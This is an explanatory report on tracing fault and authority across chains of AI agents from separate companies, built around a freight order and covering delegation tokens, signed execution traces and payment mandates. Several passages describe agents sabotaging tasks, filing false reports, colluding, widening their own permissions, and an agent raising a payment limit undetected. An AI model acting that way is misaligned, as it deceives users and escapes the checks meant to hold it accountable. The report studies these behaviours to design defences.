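Early mistakes were especially hard to find in the Magentic-One runs. Chen and colleagues report 8% accuracy in finding decisive steps in the first third of a run and 52% in the last third. They suggest that an early planning error may not show until later work fails. B makes this kind of error when it leaves a condition out of its 10:03 message and nobody notices until a plane lands in Oslo.

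### Disagreement over where a failure begins

All these scores assume that each failure has one correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) disputes this, because which step counts as the failure depends on what the observer thinks should have happened. It proposes that investigators name several candidate steps and give the reasoning for each.

The two main tests would sometimes place the fault with different agents. Suppose B omits "not by air" from its instructions to C, C books a flight, B returns a plan that mentions the flight number, and A passes the plan to the user without noticing. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, B is at fault because it made the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the order. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, if a later agent has the explicit job of catching such a mistake and could still have saved the order,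 the failure belongs to the step where that agent missed the chance. A would therefore be at fault if its job included checking the plan against the user's conditions.

A research team can choose either rule and apply it consistently, but vendors with money at stake would each argue for the rule that clears them. They could not settle that argument even with a complete log, so they would have to agree beforehand on who checks what.

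### When the log ends at the company boundary

In an opaque chain, vendor A has less information than any investigator in these experiments, where even the output-only logs contain every agent's output. If B forwards the trace header but withholds its records, A has nothing from C. A therefore seems to have little chance of finding the fault.

This is probably right for the exact step. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and the descriptions of the system, accuracy in identifying the step fell from 30% to 17%, a relative loss of more than two fifths. Accuracy in identifying the agent fell from 66% to 54%, a relative loss of less than a fifth, but that is still wrong nearly half the time and too unreliable to justify billing anyone for the failure.

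However, vendor A may not need to find the exact step. To claim its money back, it has to name the company at fault, and there are only two others. It may not even need to see inside them, because the message B sends to C is both B's output and C's input. A log of the messages passed between companies would therefore supply some of the inputs missing from Who&When, without B having to reveal its prompts or reasoning. If "not by air" is in the message from A to B but missing from the message from B to C, B is at fault.

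This is an inference, since neither Zhang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested a log of this kind. The nearest evidence comes from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Salesforce. Each agent had its own isolated computer environment and private documents, acted for a separate person or organization, and could communicate with the others only by messages. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs over 488 scenarios, using 2026 models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and sorted the failures into 20 kinds. They automated much of the sorting and had people check the important cases. They make claims about which failures occur but not about how often.

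Some of these failures would be obvious from the messages. One is scope distortion, in which an agent passes work on but drops or changes a condition, such as a price ceiling or a required approval. The lost "not by air" is an example.

Other faults would appear in the messages only as false statements. In one run, an agent preparing an antitrust report listed an expert's report as "not provided", although another agent, which it had never contacted, had the document. The team concludes that outside observers cannot tell such an error from deliberate deception without the environment logs, which record what each agent's software did. In the freight order, B might report that no ferry had space without asking a carrier. If C's log contained no question from B, vendor A would know that B had not asked C, but not whether B had lied, misread an old timetable or asked somebody else.

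In a third kind of case, no single agent is at fault, so a boundary log cannot identify one. Suppose agent A asks for delivery "by Friday, as cheaply as possible". Agent B chooses the cheapest route that arrives on Friday, which has a single ferry crossing. Agent C books a truck that is due at the port forty minutes before the ferry leaves. That is normally enough time, but a queue at the port makes the truck miss the ferry. The messages are accurate and every choice is defensible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* would allow at most attributing the failure to all the participating agents together.

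A boundary log can therefore often show which vendor lost or changed an instruction. It helps less with false reports and is of little use when nobody made a clear mistake. The log would be easy to keep, since each vendor would have to store only the messages it exchanged, with their times and the trace identifier. B and C would each hold a copy of the message between them, so comparing the copies would reveal a change made by only one of them. This check fails if they alter their copies together or if C has deleted its own, unless each message carries a signature that nobody can forge afterwards.

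## Signed records of who delegated what

A log of the messages between companies is good evidence only if nobody has altered or deleted it. If B digitally signs its booking message, a single copy held by anyone else is enough to prove what B sent.

To sign a message, B's software computes a hash of the text and processes it with a private key that only B holds. Anyone can use the matching public key, which B publishes, to check that B's key signed exactly this text. If C changes a word, the check fails. B also cannot plausibly deny having sent the original. B could still sign a more flattering version later and ask C to swap the two. Designers guard against this by including each message's hash in the next one. Once A holds a later message that contains the hash, B and C cannot replace the earlier message unnoticed.

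Signatures can also record permission. The developer of one delegation protocol argues in an article for O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that logs may show that one service called another but can't show that anyone authorized the delegation. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Agentic AI* that A2A identifies callers only at the connection level, so an agent knows its immediate caller and nobody further back. When B asks C for a booking, C can confirm that the request came from B but has no evidence that a customer wanted anything shipped.

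### OAuth token exchange

The OAuth 2.0 standard lets a person give one web service limited access to another without handing over a password. An authorization server, run by whoever manages the logins, issues an access token, a short signed file that a program presents with each request. The token contains statements called claims, including `sub`, which identifies the person, and `scope`, which lists the permissions.

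In January 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, published OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange as RFC 8693. The standard lets a program give its token to the authorization server and receive a new one for the next program in line. The new token can have an `act` claim, short for "actor", that identifies the program now acting for the person. Earlier actors are nested inside that claim, each within the one that came after it.

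Suppose that all three freight vendors accept tokens from one authorization server. Agent A's token comes from the user's own login and has her in `sub`. B's token still has her in `sub`, with B in `act` and A nested inside. If the server keeps the full history, C's token adds another layer:

```
{
  "sub": "user",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-C",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-B",
      "act": { "sub": "agent-A" } } }
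}
```

C now has the server's assurance that it is acting for a real user and that the work came through A and B, which is more than plain A2A gives it. However, the earlier actors are informational only, so C's systems should decide whether to allow the booking based on the user and the current actor, not the names nested further in. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 also does not define how servers should preserve or validate the path from one exchange to the next. One server might keep A in the token and another might leave it out.

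The nested names also omit the conditions of each delegation. They show that A delegated to B and B to C, but not that A allowed 5,000 euros and B only 4,200, or that either ruled out air freight. The server writes the whole chain by itself, so if it listed a delegation that B never made, nothing in the token would show that the entry was false.

### The IETF draft on delegation chains

In *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta (2026) try to fill both of these gaps. Their June proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires on 8 December 2026 unless a new version replaces it. It keeps the `act` claim to identify who is acting now and adds a `delegation_chain` claim with one record per hop.

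Each record gives the time of the delegation, the agent that delegated the work and the agent that received it. It may also contain the scope, a policy that software can apply, a summary in plain words and a reference to the user's original consent. The authorization server must sign every record, and the draft recommends that the delegating agent sign it too. If both sign, neither can invent a delegation alone, and the agent cannot later deny a delegation it made.

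If the freight vendors filled in the optional fields, C's token would contain two records, the newest first:

| Delegating agent | Receiving agent | Policy | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | C | Turin to Oslo, arrive by Friday, at most 4,200 euros, not by air | B and the server |
| A | B | Turin to Oslo, arrive by Friday, at most 5,000 euros, not by air | A and the server |

The scope and the policy may not become looser at any hop. If B asked for a token for C without the ban on air freight, the new policy would allow more than B's own, and the server would have to refuse. The refusal would come at 10:03, before C had booked anything, whereas a trace would show the omission only afterwards.

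This works only if someone has turned "not by air" into a policy. With ordinary scopes, A might give B the permission `freight:book`, and B might pass it on to C. The server would detect no widening, because the scope never contained the condition. B could also request the correct policy but leave the condition out of its A2A message. C would then have a token that forbids air freight and an instruction that doesn't mention it, so the outcome would depend on whether C's software applied the token.

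A server can easily check that 4,200 is less than 5,000, but comparing two policies written in a more expressive language can be impractical or impossible. In those cases, Liu and colleagues let the receiving company rely on the first server's signature as evidence that the policy did not widen.

The server can also stop and ask the user for approval. It should do this when the receiving agent is new to her, when the operation is risky (a financial transaction, for instance), or when no prior agreement covers passing the work into another company's systems. The approval page shows her who will receive the work, what they may do and whether the work is leaving the company, and she can refuse. Agent A can open this page in her browser, but B has no connection to her, so a request to approve C would have to come back through A, like any other approval in the middle of a task.

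The three vendors probably don't share an authorization server. If they don't, A's server issues a signed grant, and B takes it to B's own server, which must trust the key of A's server. Liu and colleagues give two accounts of what happens to the older records. In one passage, each record keeps the signature of the server that created it. In another, the receiving server signs the earlier records again, so that everyone can check the chain with the newest server's key. If B's server re-signs A's record, C has to trust B's server about what A authorized, unless agent A also signed the record. The draft makes the agent's signature optional, but between companies it may be the only one that B's side can't replace.

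Under the draft, if A revokes its delegation to B, any permissions B passed on also become invalid. C may not learn of this immediately, so the draft recommends tokens that expire after 5 to 15 minutes, at which point C stops accepting B's authority. Revocation does not cancel a ferry slot that C has already paid for.

Each record takes up about 500 to 1,000 bytes. Partly for this reason, the recommended limit is five hops, which would be ample for the freight order.

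### Human Delegation Provenance

An agent that delegates under the IETF draft must be able to reach an authorization server. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a lighter design, Human Delegation Provenance, which lets any agent check a delegation chain without contacting any other party. Dalugoda works at Helixar, which publishes the software for this design.

The record is again a token, but one token travels down the whole chain. When the user confirms her order, an issuer, presumably vendor A, creates the token. It contains identifiers for her and the current session, an expiry time (24 hours later by default) and a scope. The scope has a free-text field for what she wants, so it could hold her exact words: "Ship this part from Turin to Oslo by Friday, for under 5,000 euros and not by air." The scope also specifies how confidential the data is and whether the agents may store it or send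 it over a network, and it can limit the number of hops. The issuer then signs all of this.

Each agent adds one entry with its identifier, the time and a short summary of what it is about to do. The signature on an entry covers the issuer's original signature and every earlier entry. If someone removed B's entry, C's signature would no longer match.

C can check the whole token with the issuer's public key, the session identifier and a clock. C rejects the token if it has expired, a signature fails, an entry is missing, the chain is too long or the session is wrong. Dalugoda estimates that checking a ten-hop chain takes under two milliseconds.

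For the freight order, the main benefit is that C receives the user's own words in a signed token, so C could find the condition "not by air" even if B's message omitted it. But the protocol records the scope without enforcing it. C could read the condition, book a plane anyway, and pass on a token that is still valid. Dalugoda leaves enforcement to other software, which can use the token as evidence.

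Version 0.1 has a more serious weakness in a chain of separate companies because the issuer's key signs every entry. An entry for B shows that the issuer recorded a hop by B, but doesn't prove that B made it. If vendor A were the issuer, it could give its private key to B and C, but then any of them could write entries in another's name. Otherwise A would have to sign each entry on request, so the agents would again depend on contacting someone, although A would at least learn that C was involved. Dalugoda plans separate keys for each agent in version 0.2.

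The session check also works better within one company than across three. The issuer and the agents must agree on a session identifier before the token exists, so vendors B and C would need some way to learn vendor A's identifier. The A2A context identifier may not work for this, since some brokers replace it at the first hop.

### The Verified Execution Trace

The OAuth draft and Human Delegation Provenance both send the record down the chain, but neither has a rule for sending it back. The carrier could therefore have proof of the customer's identity without the customer having proof of the carrier's. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, Northeastern University, 2026) describes a design that returns the complete record to the user with the result.

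A Verified Execution Trace is a chain of signed messages, not an ordinary trace of timed calls. The user signs the first message, which contains the task, a list of the agents that may work on it and a deadline. Every agent then signs a message listing the work it has completed, the work that remains and the next recipient. Each message also repeats the user's limits and includes the hash of the previous message.

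Laws and colleagues had in mind a relay in which the last agent answers the user directly. The freight order, in which results come back through B and A, fits their format if each return counts as a step. This is how the trace would look if B dropped a condition:

| Step | Sender and recipient | Completed work | Remaining work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | User to A | None | Ship Turin to Oslo by Friday, under 5,000 euros, not by air |
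| 1 | A to B | None | The same order |
| 2 | B to C | Routes and prices compared | Book Turin to Oslo by Friday, at most 4,200 euros |
| 3 | C to B | Flight booked | Write the shipping plan |
| 4 | B to A | Shipping plan for 4,650 euros | Report to the user |
| 5 | A to user | Arrival confirmed for Friday | None |

Vendor A could show from this trace that B lost the condition. B signed step 2, which contains the hash of step 1, so B can't claim that it never received the ban on air freight. C can't claim ignorance either, because the whole trace, including the user's original order, travels with the task.

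Each agent checks the trace before it starts work. It can check either the latest signature or all of them, and Laws and colleagues recommend checking all. It also confirms that it and the sender are on the user's list, that nobody has altered the list or the deadline, that the deadline has not passed, and that it has not already accepted this step. If B picks a carrier that isn't on the list, an honest carrier will reject the job.

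The list gives the user real control, but she has to know the names first, and she has never heard of C. Vendor A could propose a list of freight companies for her to sign, but a short list might exclude the cheapest carrier and a long one would permit nearly anybody. The deadline applies only to the agents' answer, which takes about seven minutes in this case. It doesn't cover the machine part's arrival on Friday, though she might expect it to.

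After the work is done, an auditor the user trusts can use software to recheck every signature, hash and time in the trace, and to confirm that the recipient of each message is the sender of the next. If a vendor has altered one of the user's limits under its own signature, the auditor can identify that vendor. If the signature on a message from vendor B to vendor C fails, the auditor can only narrow the fault to those two, because B may have sent a bad message or C may be accusing B falsely.

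If no answer comes back by the deadline, the auditor asks every permitted agent for the longest trace it has seen, and suspects the last sender and intended recipient in the longest of these. If that trace ended at step 2, the suspects would be B and C. Laws and colleagues prove that at least one of the two is malicious, but the proof assumes that messages between honest agents always arrive and that honest agents always answer in time. In practice, a crashed server would put an honest carrier under suspicion.

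### How well the auditor finds a culprit

Valid signatures don't rule out bad behavior, so the auditor's second step is to have a language model read the contents of the trace. Laws and colleagues tested this on 20 tasks, with five attempts at each, using four agents and picking one at random to misbehave. The 13 kinds of misbehavior aimed to produce wrong answers, waste time and money, or extract other agents' private information. Without any defense, the worst kinds spoiled every task that reached the bad agent.

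On average, the auditor's suspects included the guilty agent in 98% of cases. Signature checks handled four of the 13 kinds of misconduct, narrowing the suspects to two each time. For the other nine, the language model named a single agent and was right about 97% of the time. Its accuracy was lowest, at 83%, when an agent passed on a false intermediate result, such as a freight agent falsely reporting that every ferry was full. An audit took a little over three seconds, and the signatures added negligible time to tasks that took the models about 45 seconds or more.

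These scores are far above the roughly 66% that Chen and colleagues reported for naming the agent at fault in ordinary failures, but the task was easier. The model was told that exactly one agent was an adversary, and it had to name one even if none looked guilty. Every trace contained a culprit, so the experiment didn't measure how often the model would accuse an agent when none was guilty. B may also have dropped the condition by accident, whereas these agents sabotaged the work on purpose. The results depend heavily on telling the auditor what to look for. With instructions that Laws and colleagues adapted from Zhang and colleagues' work on ordinary failures, the model found the saboteur in 64% of cases across seven kinds of misbehavior, compared with 96% using Laws and colleagues' own instructions.

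The scheme also assumes that bad agents don't collude. B and C might well collude, since they have a business relationship with each other and the customer has none with either.

### An experiment on A2A itself

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) reports a test at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology that ran agents over A2A, which Laws and colleagues did not do. The test used a chain of four parties to handle an insurance claim with invented patient data. A reimbursement client starts the request. A patient agent writes the authorization, which sets the maximum amount, payee, insurance coverage, treatment and permitted action. A hospital agent confirms the treatment, and an insurance agent decides the claim. All four parties had the path in advance, so no agent had to find or choose another.

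The researchers ran the same claim in four configurations, each of which kept the checks of the one before:

- C0 is the plain A2A workflow.
- C1 adds a signed statement from the immediate caller about itself and the claim, in the format of an existing A2A extension called Secure Passport.
- C2 adds evidence of the original authorization, which travels the whole way. It includes a hash of the authorization, the path so far, an expiry time and a number that works only once. A shared secret key protects it from changes by outsiders.
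- C3 adds the sender's own signature on every request, covering the text, the attached data, the sender and the recipient.

Any failed check stopped the request before the receiving agent acted on it or passed it on. The researchers tried 15 kinds of interference, and the checks stopped 14.

C3 stopped all five that concerned the current request: impersonating the sender, changing the text, changing the caller's statement, changing the authorization evidence in transit and resending an old request. C2 stopped nine more. Five of these changed a field in the authorization, such as the amount or the payee. The other four were an unauthorized participant, a substituted destination, reused evidence and expired evidence. C1 was not the deciding layer in any of the 15, because C3's check comes first and its signature also covers the caller's statement.

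The path check accepted the 15th change, in which Donno and colleagues widened the hospital's permissions so that it could approve the reimbursement. The check compares only the participants and their order, so it does not detect when one agent passes on more authority than it received. The researchers tested the check in isolation, and an outsider without the secret key could not have used this gap to defeat the full system.

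In a separate, more worrying test, the researchers gave the hospital agent the shared secret key, as the design would in practice, and had it behave dishonestly. It raised the maximum from 120 to 9,000 euros, and every check passed. The key proves that one of its holders made the evidence, but it doesn't show which one, or whether the amount is still the one the patient's agent wrote. In the freight order, if A, B and C shared a key, B could likewise raise the user's limit or delete "not by air", and the record would still pass C's checks.

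Donno and colleagues suggest fixing this by keeping the originator's signature in the record all the way down the chain, having each agent sign its own delegation, or using credentials that an intermediary can only make stricter. The Verified Execution Trace already keeps the user's signature, and the IETF draft prohibits widening permissions, so together they cover what this prototype lacked. Nobody seems to have combined them and tested the result over A2A.

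Security cost little time:

| Configuration | Median time | 95th percentile | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 0.02 ms | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | 1.09 ms | 1.47 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | 3.00 ms | 5.90 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| C3 | 5.11 ms | 13.21 ms | 3,870 bytes |

Each row gives the average processing time over 100 honest requests on one ordinary computer, excluding network time. All 400 honest requests went through. The researchers repeated five of the attacks 100 times each, and the checks stopped all 500 attempts. This repetition shows that the software behaves consistently, but it gives little evidence about attacks the researchers did not think of.

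A five-millisecond delay is negligible in a freight order that takes minutes, so speed is not a reason to avoid signatures. The experiment's omissions matter more. Each agent kept the one-time numbers only in the memory of a single running program, so a restart erased them. A large carrier would run many copies of its agent, and the researchers did not test whether a second copy would recognize a request that the first had already accepted. If it did not, the carrier could still book two trucks for one order.

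### Valid signatures on false statements

Suppose C signs a message reporting that the part went by truck and ferry, but ships it by plane. Every signature in the chain is valid, so the signatures would not have warned the user on Wednesday. The record is still useful, because C cannot deny having made the false report once the airline's paperwork turns up.

A misleading summary is harder to catch, because the agent that records it may not be lying. Dalugoda concedes that the protocol cannot detect when someone has tricked an agent into recording a genuine hop with a misleading description. The same problem can arise at the start of a chain. In an example from the IETF draft, the user confirms the text "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart", and the assistant then delegates inventory operations as well as cart operations. The token records this interpretation, with the stretch in meaning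 rated as medium. The rule against widening doesn't help, because it compares each hop with the one before it, not with the words the user approved.

Liu and colleagues would ask the user again when a delegation is new or risky, and show them what the next agent is allowed to do. Dalugoda would instead have software judge actions by comparing them with the recorded intent. Laws and colleagues use a language-model auditor that reads the work itself, but only after it is done. For purchases, signed payment instructions state the user's limits in a form that software can check.

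Signed records do not show whether the work was good. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that proves an agent's identity cannot guarantee its behavior. B could forward every condition, sign every message and still choose a carrier with a poor safety record.

### Every vendor has to take part

OAuth token exchange has been available since 2020, but Lotfi and colleagues note that agent protocols treat it and similar safeguards as optional. An agent therefore can't rely on the next one to use them. According to the O'Reilly article, no approach to recording delegated authority has reached mainstream use. Dalugoda cites the *2025 AI Agent Index*, which surveyed 30 deployed agent systems and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

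The designers have tried to make their systems easy to adopt. Liu and colleagues build on OAuth, which many companies already run, and a minimal version of their design omits policies, approval pages and agents' signatures. That version also omits most of what would help in the freight order. Human Delegation Provenance needs no central registry, so two companies could start using it without waiting for anyone else. Donno and colleagues attached their checks to A2A without changing the core protocol, but a remote agent can ignore an extension it doesn't support.

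Signing can help even if only some vendors adopt it, depending on which ones do. If A and B sign their messages and C does not, A can still demand B's signed message to C and check whether it included "not by air". If A and C sign and B does not, C's signatures prove what C did but do not connect it to the user's order. The record again depends on B, the middle vendor, which also has the most reason not to sign. A's best way to get B to sign is to make signing a condition of its orders.

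### Showing suppliers to one another

A complete chain reveals spending limits as well as the names that vendor B would like to protect. In the IETF draft, C's token would contain A's record as well as B's, so C, which had offered to carry the part for 4,100 euros, would see that the customer was willing to pay up to 5,000. The Verified Execution Trace also sends information back up the chain. A would see B's limit of 4,200 euros next to B's price of 4,650 and could work out most of the margin.

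Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the full chain exposes relationships between agents, which may be sensitive among competitors. They suggest using pseudonyms for agents where possible, keeping summaries short, and filtering details of the user's consent before they go to another company. Dalugoda allows agents to remove the user's identity from a token they forward, but this breaks the original signature, so they must label the token as fit for audit only. The suppliers also remain visible. Laws and colleagues think the record helps privacy, because without it nobody can establish which agents received sensitive information.

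Prasad and colleagues address disclosure most directly. The June 2026 version of their draft has separate profiles for disclosing the full chain, a subset of it, or only the current actor. Vendors could then choose how much to reveal, although a chain with missing names is less useful to a customer trying to find out who sent her part by plane.

The IETF draft describes another option, intended to keep tokens small. The authorization server stores the full chain, and the token contains only a reference to it. The vendors could agree that the server releases the names and limits only when an order has gone wrong. C would still have to receive the conditions that apply to it, but it would not see A's price ceiling, and A would not see B's margin on successful shipments. As with a shared backend for traces, the vendors would first have to agree on who runs the server.

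## Payment mandates and keeping the user's instructions intact

Signatures can only preserve a condition that an agent wrote down in the first place. In the freight order, "not by air" is part of one sentence from the user, and agents A and B each restate the order before the carrier reads anything. The condition could disappear like this:

| Sender and recipient | Message | Air freight |
|---|---|---|
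| User to A | "Ship this part from Turin to Oslo by Friday, for under 5,000 euros and not by air." | Forbidden |
| A to B | "One machine part, Turin to Oslo, arrival by Friday, under 5,000 euros, surface transport preferred." | Discouraged |
| B to C | "Turin to Oslo, delivered by Friday, at most 4,200 euros." | Not mentioned |

Neither A nor B made a gross mistake. A used a phrase from the freight trade that turned a ban into a preference. B considered the preference when it compared routes, but didn't pass it on because it expected C to send a truck. C received a clear order that a cargo flight would satisfy. B kept a price limit because it needed one, but lowered it to protect its margin.

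*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a conceptual paper from Google DeepMind, describes such losses with a term from management theory, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without questioning them. For current AI systems, safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone, and a freight booking falls well inside them. In a long chain, small misunderstandings can therefore spread while each agent acts as "an unthinking router". Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests. B could have asked whether "preferred" meant "required", but C had no ambiguity to question because its instructions were complete, though wrong.

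### No field for the objective

A2A's data format makes this loss hard for software to detect. AGNTCY points out that A2A tasks and messages have no field for the client's objective or the operation it wants. An agent card lists named skills, but a client has no standard way to pick one in its request, so the remote agent infers the job from free text. In MCP, by contrast, every tool call includes the tool's name.

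Suppose vendor C has a rule that its agent may book flights only for approved customers. Software that reads the fields of B's message finds nothing there to check against the rule, because only the language model reading the text can tell that B wants freight.

AGNTCY sketches an extension, which nobody has registered yet, in which the client declares the skill, actions and resources involved. A declaration may only narrow what the client was already allowed to request, since otherwise any client could claim powers it lacks. If B declared "book surface freight" and C's agent then began to reserve a plane, C's software would have to reject the request or pause the task for authorization. But if B declared only "book freight", C's software could still allow the plane. The user's objective would remain in prose, so a server could not check a booking against it, though a person asked for approval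 could read it.

### How much a relay loses

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tested how a text changes as language models process it repeatedly, mainly by having them translate it and using each output as the next input. One of its three setups sent the text through several languages and several models. The study concludes that some distortion is unavoidable. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, reduced the distortion, as did prompts that restricted how freely the model could rewrite.

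Unlike a translator, who should keep everything, an agent that delegates should leave some things out, such as B's route comparison when it delegates to C. The translation results therefore can't be used to estimate the rate of loss for the freight order, which has only two hops. They do suggest that having agent A copy the user's conditions word for word, instead of summarizing them, would be an easy precaution.

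The scope distortion that Shekkizhar and colleagues observed is closer to the freight order, but they did not measure how often it happened. Even a small rate would matter. Suppose that each restatement preserves a condition with probability *p*, and that losses are independent. Then all of *k* conditions survive *n* restatements with probability *p*^(*kn*). The freight order has four conditions (destination, date, price and no air freight) and two restatements. At an invented rate of 95%, the whole order would reach C intact about 66% of the time, falling to about 36% with five restatements. Real losses are probably less even, with the greatest risk to conditions that a booking can do without, like "not by air", rather than ones it needs, like the destination.

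Copying the user's sentence all the way to C would avoid the loss, but it would also reveal her price limit. A better record would give each company only the conditions it has to check.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this for purchases. It is an open protocol for payments that AI agents make on a person's behalf, and it can run as an extension of A2A. Google announced it in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

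Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, and announced version 0.2 at the same time (*We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026) said that its payments working group, chaired by people from Mastercard and Visa, would develop specifications from AP2 and Mastercard's related Verifiable Intent framework. That work was still under way in September, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*. Version 0.2 is therefore a draft that companies can build on, but the eventual standard may differ.

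AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads, cannot be prevented, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary code must carry out all the checks, and the screen on which the user gives consent, called the trusted surface, may not rely on a language model.

Mandates are signed statements of what the user has authorized. At launch there were intent, cart and payment mandates. Version 0.2 has two kinds. A checkout mandate covers what she is buying and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the card network, the merchant's payment processor and the credential provider (the service that supplies the means of payment, such as a digital wallet). Either kind can be open, setting conditions for a purchase that nobody has chosen yet, or closed, authorizing one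 particular purchase.

Who signs depends on whether the user is there when the agent buys:

| Signer | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| User | Closed mandates, after seeing the final order | Open mandates, before the agent shops |
| Merchant | The final order | The final order |
| Agent | Nothing | Closed mandates, once an order meets the conditions |
| Merchant and payment processor | A receipt for each mandate, accepting or rejecting it | The same |

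Each closed mandate contains a hash of the order that the merchant signed, so nobody can attach the user's payment to a different order. An open mandate contains the public key of the agent that may use it, so someone who steals the mandate can't use it without the matching private key. The agent also must not submit a second closed mandate under the same open one until a receipt shows that the first was rejected. This rule would stop agent A from paying for two shipments after a dropped connection, provided that ordinary code the model can't override enforces it.

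"The user signs" can mean that she signs the mandate with her own digital credential, or that vendor A, which provides the agent, signs on her behalf after she approves on its screen. In the second case, the signature proves that vendor A reported her approval. That may satisfy a merchant who trusts vendor A, but it is weaker evidence if she and vendor A later disagree about what she approved.

### A mandate for the freight order

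Suppose the user will be away when the order goes through. Agent A is the shopping agent and vendor B is the merchant, because B sells her the finished shipment. C is B's supplier and has no role in the purchase. In simplified form, she signs these two open mandates:

```
{ "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
      "allowed": [ { "id": "vendor-b", "name": "Vendor B" } ] },
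    { "type": "checkout.line_items",
      "items": [ { "id": "freight", "quantity": 1,
        "acceptable_items": [
          { "id": "TRN-OSL-SURFACE",
            "title": "Turin to Oslo, truck and ferry" } ] } ] } ],
  "cnf": "public key of agent A" }

{ "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "EUR", "max": 499999 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
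      "allowed": [ { "id": "vendor-b", "name": "Vendor B" } ] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "hash of the checkout mandate" } ],
  "cnf": "public key of agent A" }
```

The limit is 499,999 because she said "under 5,000 euros" and the protocol counts in cents. The AP2 documentation requires a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50. If one company wrote her limit in cents and another read it as euros, it would become almost half a million euros.

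Vendor B sees the checkout mandate but may not see the price limit, which is in the payment mandate. B would see the limit if it processed its own payments.

Her conditions fare very differently once A has translated them:

| What she wants | Where it fits in AP2 | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5,000 euros | Amount range | The exact price |
| Seller is vendor B | Allowed merchants and payees | The seller's identity |
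| Arrival by Friday | No standard constraint | Nothing, unless the product itself includes a delivery date |
| Not by air | Only through the choice of product | The product's code, not the route |
| A careful carrier | Nowhere | Nothing |

AP2's date constraint limits when the payment takes place, not when the goods arrive. The sample order in its documentation, for a pair of sneakers, lists "Standard Shipping" but gives no delivery date.

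Anyone may define a new constraint by giving it a unique name, a format and a procedure for checking it. Vendor A could define one called "excluded transport modes" and set it to "air". The check would fail if any leg in B's signed order was a flight or had no stated mode. A similar constraint could compare the promised arrival with Friday, but both would check only what B promises.

The most useful rule for keeping the user's instructions intact is that a merchant must treat any constraint it doesn't recognize as failed. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and the authorization rules it relies on require this. B would have to refuse the purchase, which may be inconvenient, but A could then ask the user to approve the final order herself. With an ordinary A2A extension, B would ignore the constraint it didn't understand and proceed.

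Prose can't become a constraint in this way, because ordinary code has to check it. One example in the documentation is a request for two concert tickets under $1,000, "close to the main stage". Software can check the price, but it can check the location only if someone has first turned "close" into a list of seats. Tearsheet, which covers financial technology, gives the example of an agent that books a "quiet hotel room under $250" beside a busy street. The payment is valid, but the guest doesn't get the quiet room she wanted.

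### Where the mandate stops

The user's mandate ends at vendor B. When B books with C, B makes its own purchase, and C never sees the user's conditions. According to AP2, one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but the current specification doesn't cover this. Since the user's open mandate names agent A's key, B couldn't use it to buy from C in her name. The delegation tokens proposed for OAuth address that problem separately.

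For the user, however, stopping at B may be enough. B has signed an order for truck and ferry. If C sends the part by plane, B has failed to deliver what it sold her, and she can show this without knowing that C exists. B can then pursue C under their own agreement. This avoids much of the tracing difficulty, but only when a company in the middle sells the result under its own name. If B had only put her in touch with C, she would have to sign a mandate for C.

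### Using mandates in a dispute

An investigator in a payment dispute needs both mandates and both receipts. She recomputes the hash of the merchant's signed order, repeats the merchant's checks, and confirms that the payment mandate refers to the same order and that each receipt matches its mandate. If everything matches, the documents show what the user and each company saw when they approved the purchase.

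The freight order could lead to quite different disputes:

- **The signed order specifies truck and ferry, but the part flies.** The documents prove what B promised. The user still needs the shipping papers to prove that the part flew.
- **The signed order lists an air service, although her mandate allows only surface freight.** B should have rejected the mandate, and the documents show that it did not.
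- **Her mandate allows any freight service from Turin to Oslo.** The flight was within the mandate, and the documents favor B.

A card issuer would normally have access to the payment mandate, through the network or the credential provider, but the goods are described in the checkout mandate, which the issuer must get from the merchant or the shopping agent. AP2 has no automatic way to request the checkout mandate and sets no rule for how long anyone keeps it. In October 2026 card companies were working on this gap. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has published a draft that proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer where companies could register and look up what a consumer authorized. It is meant mainly for purchases that need a record over time, such as subscriptions and running budgets.

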